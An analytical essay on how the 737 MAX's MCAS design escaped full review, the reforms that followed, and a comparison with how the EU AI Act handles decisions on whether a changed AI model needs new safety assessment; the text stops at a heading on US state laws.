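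If a reviewer had disallowed the 1-in-1,000 credit, the required failure rate would have been 1,000 times stricter, and a single-sensor design might not have met it. A full review could have changed the design this way even if nobody had questioned the assumptions about pilots. But the 1-in-1,000 figure came from an FAA document, so a busy reviewer might have accepted it.

### What Boeing's pilots tried in the simulator

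In late 2012, Boeing's pilots tested whether they could cope with false MCAS activations in a full-motion engineering simulator, both in a wind-up turn and in level flight. The simulator moved the stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the column getting heavier and watch the nose drop. Boeing reported that they could recover with the elevator alone.

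One result was much worse. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 session and found the condition "catastrophic". The session took place more than three years before the redesign, when the limit was 0.6 degrees, so it can't prove that Boeing knew what the redesigned MCAS could do, as critics often claim. It does show that a professional test pilot, who presumably expected something to fail, could take more than twice the four seconds that Boeing allowed. An FAA reviewer who had seen the result could have asked why airline pilots would be any faster.

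The evidence conflicts on whether Boeing repeated the tests after the redesign. According to the NTSB, pilots re-evaluated the hazards in the simulator after March 2016 and left the ratings unchanged. The KNKT contradicts itself. In one passage, it says that pilots tried the full low-speed command of 2.5 degrees and rated it only minor, so the high-speed case still determined the overall rating. In a later passage, it says that Boeing never simulated the failure beyond 0.6 degrees.

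This contradiction is frustrating because resolving it would help show what the FAA would have done. If Boeing's pilots tried the larger command and found it easy to handle, FAA pilots in the same simulator would probably have agreed. If nobody tried it, a reviewer would only have needed to ask for the test.

Even a test at 2.5 degrees would have left out most of what the accident crews faced, because Boeing moved the stabilizer directly and did not simulate the faulty vane that would cause a false activation. On the accident flights, the vane's bad reading also set off the stick shaker and warnings that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alarms at once would affect the pilots' response. Boeing said it had wanted to study the response to an unwanted MCAS movement whatever the cause. But the cause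 determined what else was happening in the cockpit, which matters because a crew has to notice that the stabilizer is moving before it can respond.

When the Joint Authorities Technical Review used the simulator in 2019, its hand-operated trim wheel also did not reproduce the forces on the real one, so pilots could not have discovered there how hard the wheel was to turn at high speed with the aircraft badly out of trim.

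### What the airline crews did

Three crews encountered this failure in service, two on the accident flights and one on the Lion Air flight the day before the first crash.

| Boeing's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily notice the movement and counter it with the column | The Lion Air pilots pulled back within two or three seconds, but the crew that survived needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem |
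| No exceptional strength is needed | The force on the column reached 103 pounds before the Lion Air crash, against a regulatory limit of 75 |
| Pilots immediately trim away the extra force | The captain of flight 610 first used the trim switches after about ten seconds, and the first officer later trimmed too little; the Ethiopian captain only partly reversed the first command |
| Pilots carry out the memorized procedure | The surviving crew used the cutout switches after 12 activations; the crew of flight 610 never did; the Ethiopian crew did, but with the aircraft still out of trim |

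The captain of flight 610 pulled on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated, well within the time Boeing allowed. He then countered MCAS more than 20 times in about six minutes, and lost the aircraft only after handing control to the first officer. So a more realistic reaction time would not have fixed Boeing's analysis by itself. Boeing's larger error was to assume that a pilot who reacted quickly would also trim fully every time, even with alarms sounding.

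The last assumption was also weak because pilots learn to recognize a runaway stabilizer by its continuous movement, and MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts with pauses in between. The KNKT pointed out that this did not look like a typical runaway. It also thought the noise of the stick shaker might have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel, one of the cues Boeing relied on.

Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, said that the pilots had not responded "in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would". By naming both organizations, he endorsed the main premise of the shared-mistake view.

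### The accident reports and the dispute about the crews

The Indonesian investigators, the KNKT, published their final report on the Lion Air crash in October 2019. They blamed design and mechanical problems and poor pilot training, as DW reported in *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019). They found that a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS and that Boeing had underestimated the effect. They described the assumptions that Boeing and the FAA used about pilots as industry standards.

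The KNKT was also critical of the crew. The captain did not tell the first officer that he had been trimming against the aircraft again and again, so the first officer took over without knowing what he had to do. The two men were each absorbed in their own task, and their coordination broke down. (The previous crew had not helped. Its captain reported the airspeed and altitude warnings to maintenance staff but left out the stick shaker and the cutout switches.)

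Ethiopia's accident investigators published their final report in December 2022 and gave the repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the probable cause. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had played a central part but objected that the investigators had said too little about the crew. It published its own comments, arguing that the pilots' inadequate use of electric trim and poor control of engine thrust were also part of the cause, and that the airline had not prepared its crews properly after the Lion Air crash. France's investigation bureau, which had helped read the flight recorders, raised similar objections, citing mistakes the crew had made before MCAS first activated and poor coordination between the two pilots.

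The Ethiopian investigators and the NTSB also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's manufacture, while the NTSB thought an object, most likely a bird, had struck the vane. Neither explanation does much to defend the design, since birds are a foreseeable hazard and MCAS would have received the same false reading either way.

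All the agencies had interests at stake. Ethiopia's government owned the airline, and the United States had designed and certified the aircraft. But the flight data partly support the American and French criticism. The crew left takeoff thrust on, and the aircraft flew so fast that the stabilizer became harder to move by hand.

The dispute suggests how an FAA reviewer might have judged the design in 2016. Even after two crashes, experienced investigators thought that better flying could have saved one of the aircraft. A reviewer who had seen no crashes could easily have believed that competent pilots would manage. This doesn't show that Boeing's assumptions were sound. A manufacturer has to design for the crews that will fly the aircraft, including tired or inexperienced ones, and the NTSB had itself criticized the assumptions in 2019.

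### Why the FAA kept the MAX flying after the first crash

The FAA's conduct after the Lion Air crash comes closest to testing this view. By then the agency knew that MCAS existed, that one bad sensor could trigger it and that it could activate repeatedly, yet its emergency order again relied on pilots to respond.

In December 2018, FAA staff used a standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, to estimate that an uncorrected MCAS would cause about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described the decision to let the aircraft keep flying as gambling with public safety.

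The decision looks less strange when the estimate is converted into a rate. Suppose, for illustration, that 4,000 aircraft would each fly 2,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 240 million hours in total. Fifteen accidents would then mean one every 16 million hours. About 250 aircraft were in service at the time of the first crash. At that rate, they would have had about a 3 percent chance of an accident in a year, and Boeing was expected to have new software ready well before the year was over.

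So the FAA could believe that the design was unacceptable in the long run but that the repair could wait some months. The agency's procedures allow for this. The Joint Authorities Technical Review explains that the FAA compares the risk during a repair program with a guideline for how much risk it will tolerate. Some members of the panel wanted the guideline cut to between 10 and 25 percent of its normal value after a fatal crash, because a second accident with the same cause does far more damage than the first.

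The second crash came less than five months after the first. This is much more likely to be because the estimate was too low and the FAA had too much confidence in its order to pilots than because of very bad luck.

The FAA had some reason to doubt that crews would reliably follow a new emergency procedure. After a Helios Airways 737 crashed in 2005, it ordered crews to put on their oxygen masks whenever the altitude warning horn sounded. An FAA inspector was later in the cockpit of a major US airline's 737 when the horn sounded, and the crew did not put on their masks. The FAA eventually required crews to review the procedure before the first flight of the day. The panel gave this as an example of how a new procedure can fail, and suggested similar briefings after future accidents.

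This evidence shows that the FAA shared Boeing's faith in pilots even after 189 people had died, but it doesn't show that the agency would have approved MCAS in 2016. Letting an aircraft fly while its maker repairs a fault is different from certifying it with the fault. Within days of identifying MCAS, the FAA had told Boeing to address the software, so it did not accept the design as it stood.

The risk estimate counts against the view in one respect. Once FAA staff allowed for some crews failing to respond correctly, the illustrative figures above give a fatal accident every 16 million hours, about 60 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. A similar calculation in 2016 would have given them a strong reason to reject the design. The certification process did not require one, because the major rating was already based on the assumption that crews would respond correctly.

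### Signs that a reviewer might have objected

The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. Its view deserves some deference because the panel was international and its FAA members had not worked on the MAX. But the panel formed this view after the crashes, when everyone knew which system to examine, and it did not specify which changes the FAA would have demanded or why.

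A reviewer could have found grounds in the FAA's rules to object to the design. The NTSB pointed out that the guidance lets manufacturers assume that pilots will respond correctly, partly on the condition that they design their systems and warnings to minimize crew errors. The rules also require an analysis of the warnings a crew will receive and the action it must take. A reviewer who applied them strictly would have examined the alarms that Boeing left out of its simulator tests.

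In a 2013 study by NASA researchers, airline pilots took substantially longer to recognize and respond to abnormal events than the guidance allowed, even when they expected them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced the three-second reaction time back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Anyone who knew this research in 2016 could have challenged the four-second assumption.

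Few people at the FAA knew this or were in a position to use it. The certification service had very few human factors specialists. The agency had known that its methods were weak since at least 2002, when a joint study with industry reported that there was no way to estimate the probability of human error with a particular design, and that the methods for predicting how crews would respond needed improvement. In 2016, the relevant safety assessment guidance still dated from 1988.

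An exchange from January 2016 suggests how a disagreement might have gone. FAA staff were concerned that the many small differences between the NG and the MAX might together mean that pilots needed more than Level B training. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for counting the differences together and that FAA guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this on January 26, about two months before the MCAS redesign. The staff had asked a good question but dropped it because the written guidance supported Boeing's position, as it did on pilot response.

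### The tanker and the repaired MCAS

Boeing had already put a version of MCAS with more safeguards on the KC-46, its 767-based tanker for the US Air Force. The Air Force said in 2019 that the tanker's version compares readings from two sensors and gives the pilots' inputs priority.

The tanker's design proves that a two-sensor MCAS was feasible and that Boeing knew how to build one. It does not prove that the MAX design was negligent, because the two aircraft differ too much. A tanker's weight and balance change as it pumps out fuel, and a military customer can set its own requirements. Boeing's engineers had used the tanker as a reason not to treat MCAS as new. A reviewer who tested that claim by comparing the two designs would have noticed that the MAX version lacked the tanker's protections.

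The version that returned to service in 2020 is closer to the tanker's, because it compares two sensors and has the other limits Boeing described in a statement after the Indonesian report. According to the FAA's return-to-service review, the new software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if the two sensor readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees with the flaps up. The sensor readings differed by about 21 degrees on Lion Air flight 610 and 59 degrees on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302.

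The FAA also required a working alert for disagreement between the sensors, revised emergency procedures and simulator training. By 2020 the agency was under intense pressure from Congress, the victims' families and foreign regulators, so its strictness then is poor evidence of how strict it would have been in 2016. The technical changes are better evidence. Boeing could make the most important one, comparing the sensors, with vanes that every MAX already had, so a reviewer who asked for it in 2016 would not have been asking for new hardware.

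### How a review in 2016 might have gone

Nobody with all the facts and no stake in the program examined MCAS in 2016, so it is uncertain whether a full review would have accepted the design. Boeing's engineers had most of the facts and accepted it even after discussing false readings and the June test flight. Some FAA staff also had important facts. The KNKT found that Boeing had briefed the agency's flight-test staff on the 2.5-degree authority and had given the FAA an updated description of MCAS in a system document. There is no sign that anyone who received this information objected.

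A review that only checked Boeing's paperwork against the guidance would probably have approved the design, because the guidance supported the assumptions behind the "major" rating, and that rating allowed a single sensor. FAA staff who reread the documents after the first crash found them unclear but found no breach of the rules. A review would probably have rejected the design if it had put ordinary airline crews in a simulator with a faulty vane and all the alarms it triggers. But no rule in 2016 required such a test, and few people at the FAA would have thought to ask for one.

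Most real reviews fall somewhere between the two. The most likely objection is that a system able to move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees should not depend on one vane when the aircraft has two. Boeing could have replied that its hazard rating allowed this, and the FAA might have given way, as it did over training. But specialists routinely ask about single sensors, and changing the design would have been easier than a long argument.

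Insisting on the second sensor would have prevented both crashes, even if the FAA had still believed that every pilot responds in four seconds. The two vanes disagreed widely on both accident flights, so even a crude comparison of their readings would have kept MCAS from activating.

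## How the rules on design changes were rewritten after the crashes

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on December 27, 2020, less than six weeks after the FAA let the MAX fly again. In it, Congress addressed all four explanations: concealment, vague rules, excessive delegation and unrealistic assumptions about pilots. Some provisions took effect directly. Others required the FAA to write new regulations, and one of the most important of those is years late.

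### What manufacturers must now disclose

The Act requires the FAA to collect "safety critical information" from any company that holds or wants approval for an airliner design, even if the agency has delegated the approval work. This requirement would have applied to MCAS on several grounds, and would have covered analyses that Boeing kept internal in 2016.

| What the manufacturer must submit | What this would have covered in 2016 |
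|---|---|
| Design details and failure modes of any system that operates a safety-critical flight function "without being commanded by the flight crew" | MCAS, including its single sensor and its 2.5-degree authority |
| Any failure that the manufacturer "anticipates or has concluded" would be hazardous or catastrophic | The hazardous rating, and the simulator finding about pilots who took more than ten seconds |
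| Any handling problem that meets the rules only with the help of software | The control column that became too light near a stall |
| Any "design or analysis change that would materially alter" an earlier submission | The redesign of March 30, 2016 |

The FAA must also make sure pilots' manuals describe any such automatic system and explain what to do when it fails. An FAA official could no longer agree to leave a function like MCAS out of the manual, as one did in 2016.

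A company that knowingly breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The FAA must also revoke the airline pilot's license of anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about these matters on a manufacturer's behalf. (This looks like a response to the allegations against Boeing's technical pilots.)

The duty to report later changes is the most relevant to the redesign. Boeing would have had to report the increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees under almost any reading of "materially", because it changed both what MCAS did and what it could do if it activated by mistake. It is less clear whether Boeing would have had to report the higher activation threshold, which its engineers called minimal in June 2016. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had complained that the FAA never clearly defined "material", and the manufacturer still has to decide whether a change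 is material before the FAA sees it.

### Who classifies a change now

Formally, the FAA decides which design changes are significant enough to need a system safety assessment. Congress told the agency to require one for each design change "that the Administrator determines is significant" (the Administrator heads the FAA), and an update for each later change that meets the same test. The manufacturer must supply the data and assumptions behind the assessment, and FAA staff must review them.

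The Act also requires a company applying for an amended type certificate to start by listing, in a single document, all the new systems and planned changes it knows about. Because the company can still make changes later, the FAA must set several milestones during certification at which it checks whether changes have made a system "novel or unusual".

The milestones come closer than anything else in the Act to fixing what went wrong in March 2016, when no procedure clearly required anyone to look at MCAS again. A scheduled check can still happen when no engineer thinks a change is worth mentioning. But the check will work only if the FAA compares the current design with the one it last examined, rather than only with the previous version, as Boeing's engineers did.

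Congress also asked for guidance to ensure "appropriate review" of any change that leads to a hazard rating of major or higher. Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS as major in ordinary flight, so the redesign would have qualified for this review. But the manufacturer proposes the rating, and a slightly more optimistic one would keep a change below the threshold for review.

Another provision requires the FAA to convene a team for each new airliner project, including specialists in flight controls, software, human factors and pilot training. The team advises the FAA on which findings it should make itself rather than delegate, and the FAA must respond to each recommendation in writing. A joint team would have given the FAA's pilots and safety engineers an obvious place to combine what each group knew about MCAS.

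### Limits on delegation

A 2018 law required the FAA to "delegate fully" each function listed in a company's approved manual, unless an inspection or investigation gave the agency a reason to withhold any of them. Congress removed those words in 2020.

It also restricted what the FAA can delegate. Under the U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates*, except for routine tasks, the agency "may not delegate any finding of compliance" for a critical design feature of an airliner until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about human factors. A feature is critical if its failure, alone or combined with other failures, could be hazardous or catastrophic, and the definition expressly includes novel or unusual features.

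The FAA can still delegate the findings to the company's own unit once the agency has checked the assumptions. This condition would have applied to MCAS, which Boeing rated as hazardous in the outer part of the flight envelope. The FAA would have had to examine the four-second response time before it delegated the two safety assessments in the winter of 2016–17.

Congress also required FAA approval for each newly selected authorized representative. This requirement, in the U.S. Code's *Approval of Organization Designation Authorization Unit Members*, has applied since January 2022 and gives the FAA 30 days to decide. It partly restores the older system, in which the FAA appointed representatives itself, but the company still selects the candidates.

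The FAA must assign its own specialists to advise the representatives and monitor their work. Neither the FAA nor the company may prohibit a representative from contacting FAA staff, so Boeing could hardly keep its old limits on that contact.

The rules on pressure are less helpful for a case like MCAS. The U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* defines interference as "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats, or other duties that conflict with a representative's work for the FAA. It allows fines for supervisors who interfere and requires representatives to report interference promptly.

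But when a representative asked about the single sensor in December 2015, his colleagues reassured him, which is not interference under this definition. He would now be free to call the FAA, but these provisions do not require him to. The FAA would still depend on the company to disclose the problem.

### Assumptions about pilots

Better disclosure would achieve little if FAA reviewers still applied the old assumptions about pilots. The Act therefore directs the FAA to require safety assessments that consider a failure's effects on the whole aircraft and use "realistic pilot response times", though it doesn't specify what those times are. Congress also ordered an expert review of the existing assumptions, including those for failures that trigger "multiple, and possibly conflicting, warnings and alerts", which fairly describes what the accident crews faced. It told the FAA to consider differences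 in pilots' skill and training around the world.

"Realistic" could prove as open to interpretation as "material". A manufacturer and the FAA could both call a four-second pilot response time realistic, as they effectively did before the crashes. A skeptical reviewer can at least cite the word, whereas FAA staff had nothing similar to cite when they disagreed with Boeing over training in January 2016.

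### The unfinished Changed Product Rule

The Act required the FAA, when applying the Changed Product Rule, to make sure that its staff evaluate changes from an "integrated whole aircraft system perspective", including how they interact with existing systems. This evaluation would cover the angle-of-attack vane, which the old rule left out because MCAS relied on the vane without altering it. The agency also had to define the rule's key terms and develop objective criteria for "substantial" and "significant" changes.

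Congress went further and asked the FAA to determine to what extent certain features should rule out an amended type certificate. One was flight-control software that a new version of an aircraft needs for stability but its predecessor did not. Congress also asked the agency to consider a time limit for amending old certificates. Depending on the FAA's conclusions, a future aircraft like the MAX might need a new type certificate.

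The FAA missed the December 27, 2023 deadline for finishing this work. In May 2024 Congress gave the agency until November 2025 to propose a revised rule and until May 2027 to issue a final version. In 2026 an FAA advisory committee was still proposing clarifications to the existing text.

The 2024 instructions are also narrower. They concern exceptions, such as those for newer standards that would be impractical to meet. Before the FAA grants an exception of that kind for a significant change, it must notify the public and take comments. This may discourage weak exceptions, but it would not have led anyone to re-examine the angle-of-attack vane.

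The Department of Transportation inspector general's 2021 audit contained 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them. The inspector general's office lists two as still open, both closely related to MCAS. One is to update the Changed Product Rule. The other is to have the Aircraft Evaluation Group, which sets pilot training requirements, formally document its approvals and record what it learns from test flights.

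The FAA has closed 12 of the 14 recommendations, but it has not finished work on the rule that determines how much of a changed aircraft needs another review.

### The 737-7 and the 737-10

The FAA approved two more versions of the MAX in 2026, the smaller 737-7 on August 3 and the larger 737-10 on October 20. The FAA (2026) said that it had "performed or directly reviewed" significant work on the 737-7's flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and cockpit alerts. It required changes to the flight-control software and the alerts. It also required a redesigned engine anti-ice system, because the old one could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it.

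This is far more involvement than the FAA had with MCAS. But the description is the agency's own, and the MAX's flight controls were under close scrutiny after two crashes, so this is weaker evidence of how the FAA would handle an obscure function on an aircraft with no such history.

The 737-10 is a somewhat better test. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, describes it as the first commercial aircraft that the FAA certified under the full requirements of the 2020 Act, including those on safety assessments and human factors. Congress did, however, waive one deadline, on cockpit alerts, for both models. By July 2026, Boeing had flown 976 test flights. Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) lists flight testing as 100 percent complete that month and system safety assessments as 32 percent complete.

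That order of work is a little worrying. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had criticized Boeing for submitting the original MAX's assessments too late for the FAA to influence the design, and about two-thirds of the assessments for the 737-10 were unfinished when flight testing ended. But the number of completed assessments is a poor measure of how much analysis the engineers had done, and some of the remaining work may have been final paperwork.

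The software problem that delayed the 737-10 came up late. On September 26, Boeing disclosed that pilots could lose some automated guidance after abandoning a landing. If the flight path then changed, the system that manages climbs and descents could revert to a simpler mode, according to Airways Magazine's *Boeing Taps Ackerman to Review Aircraft Certification*. The crew would then need extra steps to use the automation on the next approach, but they could still control the aircraft.

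Two days later, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said the agency would delay the 737-10 "until we're satisfied that we don't have an issue here". *FAA delays Boeing 737 MAX 10 certification over software* (Pope, 2026) reports that GE Aerospace supplied the software and that Boeing was already developing an update. WestJet had aircraft with the same software and had seen no such events in service. Boeing made the problem public, but it is not clear who first found it.

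The FAA scheduled a review board for October 2. Ryan reports that the agency later determined that the problem did not pose a safety concern. That finding ended the certification delay, whether or not Boeing had finished its update by then. Ostrower reports in *Boeing and FAA hold final meeting to clear 737 Max 10* that Boeing and the FAA held the final certification board meeting on October 16. Approval followed four days later.

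The episode is mildly encouraging because Boeing disclosed a software problem and the FAA held up a commercially important aircraft until it had an answer. But the fault was known and already affected some aircraft in service, whose operators Boeing had notified. A change that its designers think is harmless is a harder case, because they have no fault to report.

### New requirements for the existing fleet

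The 2020 Act required new airliner designs to have a modern system for alerting pilots after a December 2022 deadline. Neither new MAX model was ready by then. Air Freight News reported in *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10* that Congress waived the deadline for both and in return required safety improvements across the whole MAX fleet.

The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) describes two improvements. One is a "synthetic" angle-of-attack system, which estimates the angle from other flight data so the aircraft can check its two vanes. The other lets pilots shut off stall and overspeed warnings, such as the stick shaker that a faulty vane set off on both accident flights.

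The deadlines run from the approval of the 737-10. From October 2027, the FAA may not issue an airworthiness certificate to a newly built MAX unless it has both improvements or their equivalents. From October 2029, nobody may operate an older MAX under US rules without them. The FAA still has to approve the design changes for the other models, and its plan for monitoring the retrofit covers only aircraft registered in the United States.

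The new system provides a third source for identifying which vane is wrong when the two disagree. The two-vane comparison that Boeing added in 2020 can only detect that one is wrong and turn MCAS off.

### The return of airworthiness certificates

In July 2026, the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from July 20, a decision that did not reverse the reforms (FAA, 2026). The Associated Press reported the announcement in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026).

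An airworthiness certificate confirms that one finished aircraft matches the approved design and is in condition to fly safely. Regulators approve the design separately, with a type certificate, so the July decision gave Boeing no new power over design changes. Stricter checks on finished aircraft would not have removed the flaws in MCAS, because those flaws were part of the approved design.

The FAA had taken this authority away for the MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternating weeks. After eight months of data, the FAA concluded that the two were reporting comparable production quality and that its inspectors would be more useful earlier in manufacturing.

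Alternating weeks was a sensible way to compare the two groups, but Boeing's inspectors knew about the comparison, and similar results could also mean that both groups were missing the same defects. The FAA continues to inspect and audit the factories. In 2024, after an inspector general's audit of Boeing's production, Senator Tammy Duckworth said the FAA was "not effectively holding Boeing accountable", according to her office's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*. Her complaint was about factories, so it is not evidence about design approval.

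### Whether the manufacturer is still the gatekeeper

Some critics argue that the reforms leave the manufacturer in charge of what the FAA sees. The text of the Act partly supports them. The duty to disclose a dangerous failure covers what the company "anticipates or has concluded", so an engineer who wrongly concludes that a failure is minor does not have to report it under that duty. The initial list of changes includes only those "then known", and the company has to judge which later changes are material.

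The penalties are small for a company of Boeing's size. The maximum fine for one violation of the disclosure rules equals the discount per plane that Boeing had promised Southwest if the FAA required simulator training for the MAX. The FAA can fine a company only for a knowing violation, and the failure to convict Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, illustrates how hard it can be to prove what someone knew. A civil case has a lower standard of proof, however. The FAA also kept the power to revoke or refuse a type certificate, which would hurt a company far more than a fine.

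In 2021, the Department of Transportation OIG wrote that it was "not clear" whether the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk safety concerns in Boeing's unit. The agency has since closed most of the recommendations, so this judgment may be out of date.

The criticism is weaker for systems like MCAS. A company must disclose any system that operates a safety-critical flight function without a pilot's command, regardless of the system's hazard rating or novelty. Under this rule, Boeing would have had to disclose MCAS even if it called the system an addition to Speed Trim. Disclosure of other changes still depends more on the company's judgment, and a regulator has few ways to discover a change that nobody mentions.

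### Whether the reforms cost too much time

The opposite complaint is that the new process slows certification without making aircraft much safer. The obvious example is the 737-7, which is only a smaller version of the original MAX. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 for Commercial Flight* (Goytia, 2026) dates the start of the 737-7's review to 2018, so approval took about eight years, compared with roughly five for the original. A Boeing executive named the transition to new certification processes as one of the difficulties.

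Certification work has also delayed Boeing's larger 777-9. Airways Magazine reports that in September 2026 Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said the company could not begin one set of flight tests because a certification plan for an engine seal was incomplete. Boeing has since appointed an executive to review how it handles certification, in preparation for its next airliner. Waiting for a complete plan may help, because an outdated certification plan was one reason the FAA's engineers misunderstood MCAS.

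It is hard to say how much of the 737-7's eight years the Act added, because the MAX was grounded for 20 months of that time and Boeing also had to fix a defect in the anti-ice system. The fix took time but made the engine inlet safer. Boeing had asked for an exemption that would have let the FAA certify the 737-7 before the fix. It withdrew the request in early 2024, days after Senator Tammy Duckworth urged its chief executive to do so, according to her office.

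The September software delay is a clearer example for the critics. Alaska Airlines had expected the 737-10's approval by the end of that month, so the review delayed it by about three weeks, and it found no safety concern. That was a fairly short delay for a safety check, and the FAA could not have known the result beforehand.

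## Who decides when a changed AI model needs a new safety review

AI developers, like Boeing, have to decide which product changes need another safety review. They face this decision far more often, because they can easily change a model that people are already using. In the European Union, California, New York and Illinois, the law leaves the first decision to the developer. The laws differ in the wording the developer must apply, and in what anyone else can do if the developer gets it wrong.

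### How a released model changes

An AI model's behavior depends largely on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. After releasing a model, a developer can change the weights by training it further. The developer can also leave the weights alone and rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), let the model spend longer on each problem, or connect it to new tools such as a web browser or an email account. Most people use models that run on the developer's computers, so the developer can replace the old version overnight without users noticing.

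Giving a model new permissions can affect its safety as much as retraining it. A model that writes convincing scam emails becomes more dangerous once it can send them, even though its weights are the same. Similarly, the 737 MAX's angle-of-attack vane became more dangerous once MCAS relied on it, though the vane itself had not changed.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run (the stage that builds a model's general abilities) as a single model, including versions the provider trains further before or after release.

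A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that this test never applies to the original provider.

So the original provider never reaches a point at which its model counts as new and has to start again. The Commission expects it to assess risks continuously instead, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. This closes one loophole, because a provider cannot argue that its duties ended with the first version. But somebody still has to judge how much new work each change needs. (The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though the Commission will base its enforcement on its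 own reading.)

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives more detailed instructions. It is part of a voluntary code of practice that providers can sign as one way of complying with the Act. A provider that signs must assess a model's risks before release and explain in a Model Report why they are acceptable. It must repeat the full process whenever it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has "materially undermined" that explanation, although it can reuse any earlier work that still holds.

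One example in the code is a material change in what the model can do, tends to do or has access to, whether it comes from more training, new tools or more computing time per answer. A serious incident can also count, as can a better test that casts doubt on the old results, even if nobody has changed the model.

Under the code, a provider must finish any reassessment triggered by a deliberate change before releasing that change. Boeing had no such clear duty when it expanded MCAS.

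The provider decides whether a change is material, but the code limits its freedom. The Model Report must list foreseeable conditions under which the provider's case for release would no longer hold, so the provider would find it hard to dismiss one of them when it occurs. The report must also outline how the provider plans to develop the model over the next six months.

For its most capable models, the provider must also send an updated report at least every six months to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. This could catch a series of small changes that each seemed unimportant alone. The provider can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access have not changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month.

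Under the code, a company's heads of research or products can be responsible for managing the risks, but an executive who runs neither should monitor how they do it.

### The lighter route for similar models

A provider can avoid some of this work if it judges a model to be "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which the code calls a safe reference model. The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment, and the AI Office must have received its report. The provider then compares the two models on each risk:

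- It must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
- The new model must score no higher on quick tests of its general abilities and of those relevant to the risk. The provider can disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- The provider must know of no other difference that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater.

The provider makes this judgment itself and justifies it in the Model Report. If the model qualifies, the provider does not have to bring in independent evaluators to test it for that risk, give outside researchers free access to it after release, or publish a summary of the report. If the model qualifies on every risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates.

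These exemptions make sense for something like a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, which would otherwise repeat much the same tests. But a provider's own low estimate of the risk also exempts it from the outside testing most likely to show that the estimate is wrong. Boeing's "major" rating for MCAS had a similar effect.

The code seems to prevent the Boeing engineers' mistake of comparing each version only with the one before. A model that took the lighter route has skipped parts of the full assessment, so it apparently cannot serve as the reference for the next model. But any model that was on the market before the code was published in July 2025 can be a reference without having gone through the full assessment, unless the provider has reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

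If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. The newer model can apparently stay on the market in the meantime.

### What the Commission can do about a wrong decision

The AI Office receives Model Reports but does not approve them. A provider must supply the first report by the time it puts the model on the market, and any updated report within five business days of signing off the update. A changed model could therefore be in use before anyone at the AI Office has read why the provider considered it safe. The provider can take up to 15 more business days if it sends a shorter interim report and the Office thinks the provider is acting in good faith.

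The Commission can step in later. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Three weeks after that date, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties.

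CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* explains that the Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers only when those are not enough. This is a reasonable way to settle what "material" means in practice, but it works only for changes the Office hears about.

Staffing may be a problem as well. In 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people. They praised the existing staff but complained that it was "nobody's job" to follow frontier AI development. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

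The Commission makes the first decision itself in one situation, when a provider asks it to accept that a model poses no systemic risk despite being trained with enough computing power to fall under the strictest rules. If the Commission agrees, the provider must still notice any "substantial change" in the facts behind that decision and report it to the Commission, which can then reverse the decision.

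The AI Act also has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use in recruitment. Most of these rules apply from December 2027. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), they will generally cover systems already in service by then only if their designs change significantly afterward. As under the Changed Product Rule, an older design can remain exempt from newer requirements until somebody decides that a change is significant.

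### California, New York and Illinois

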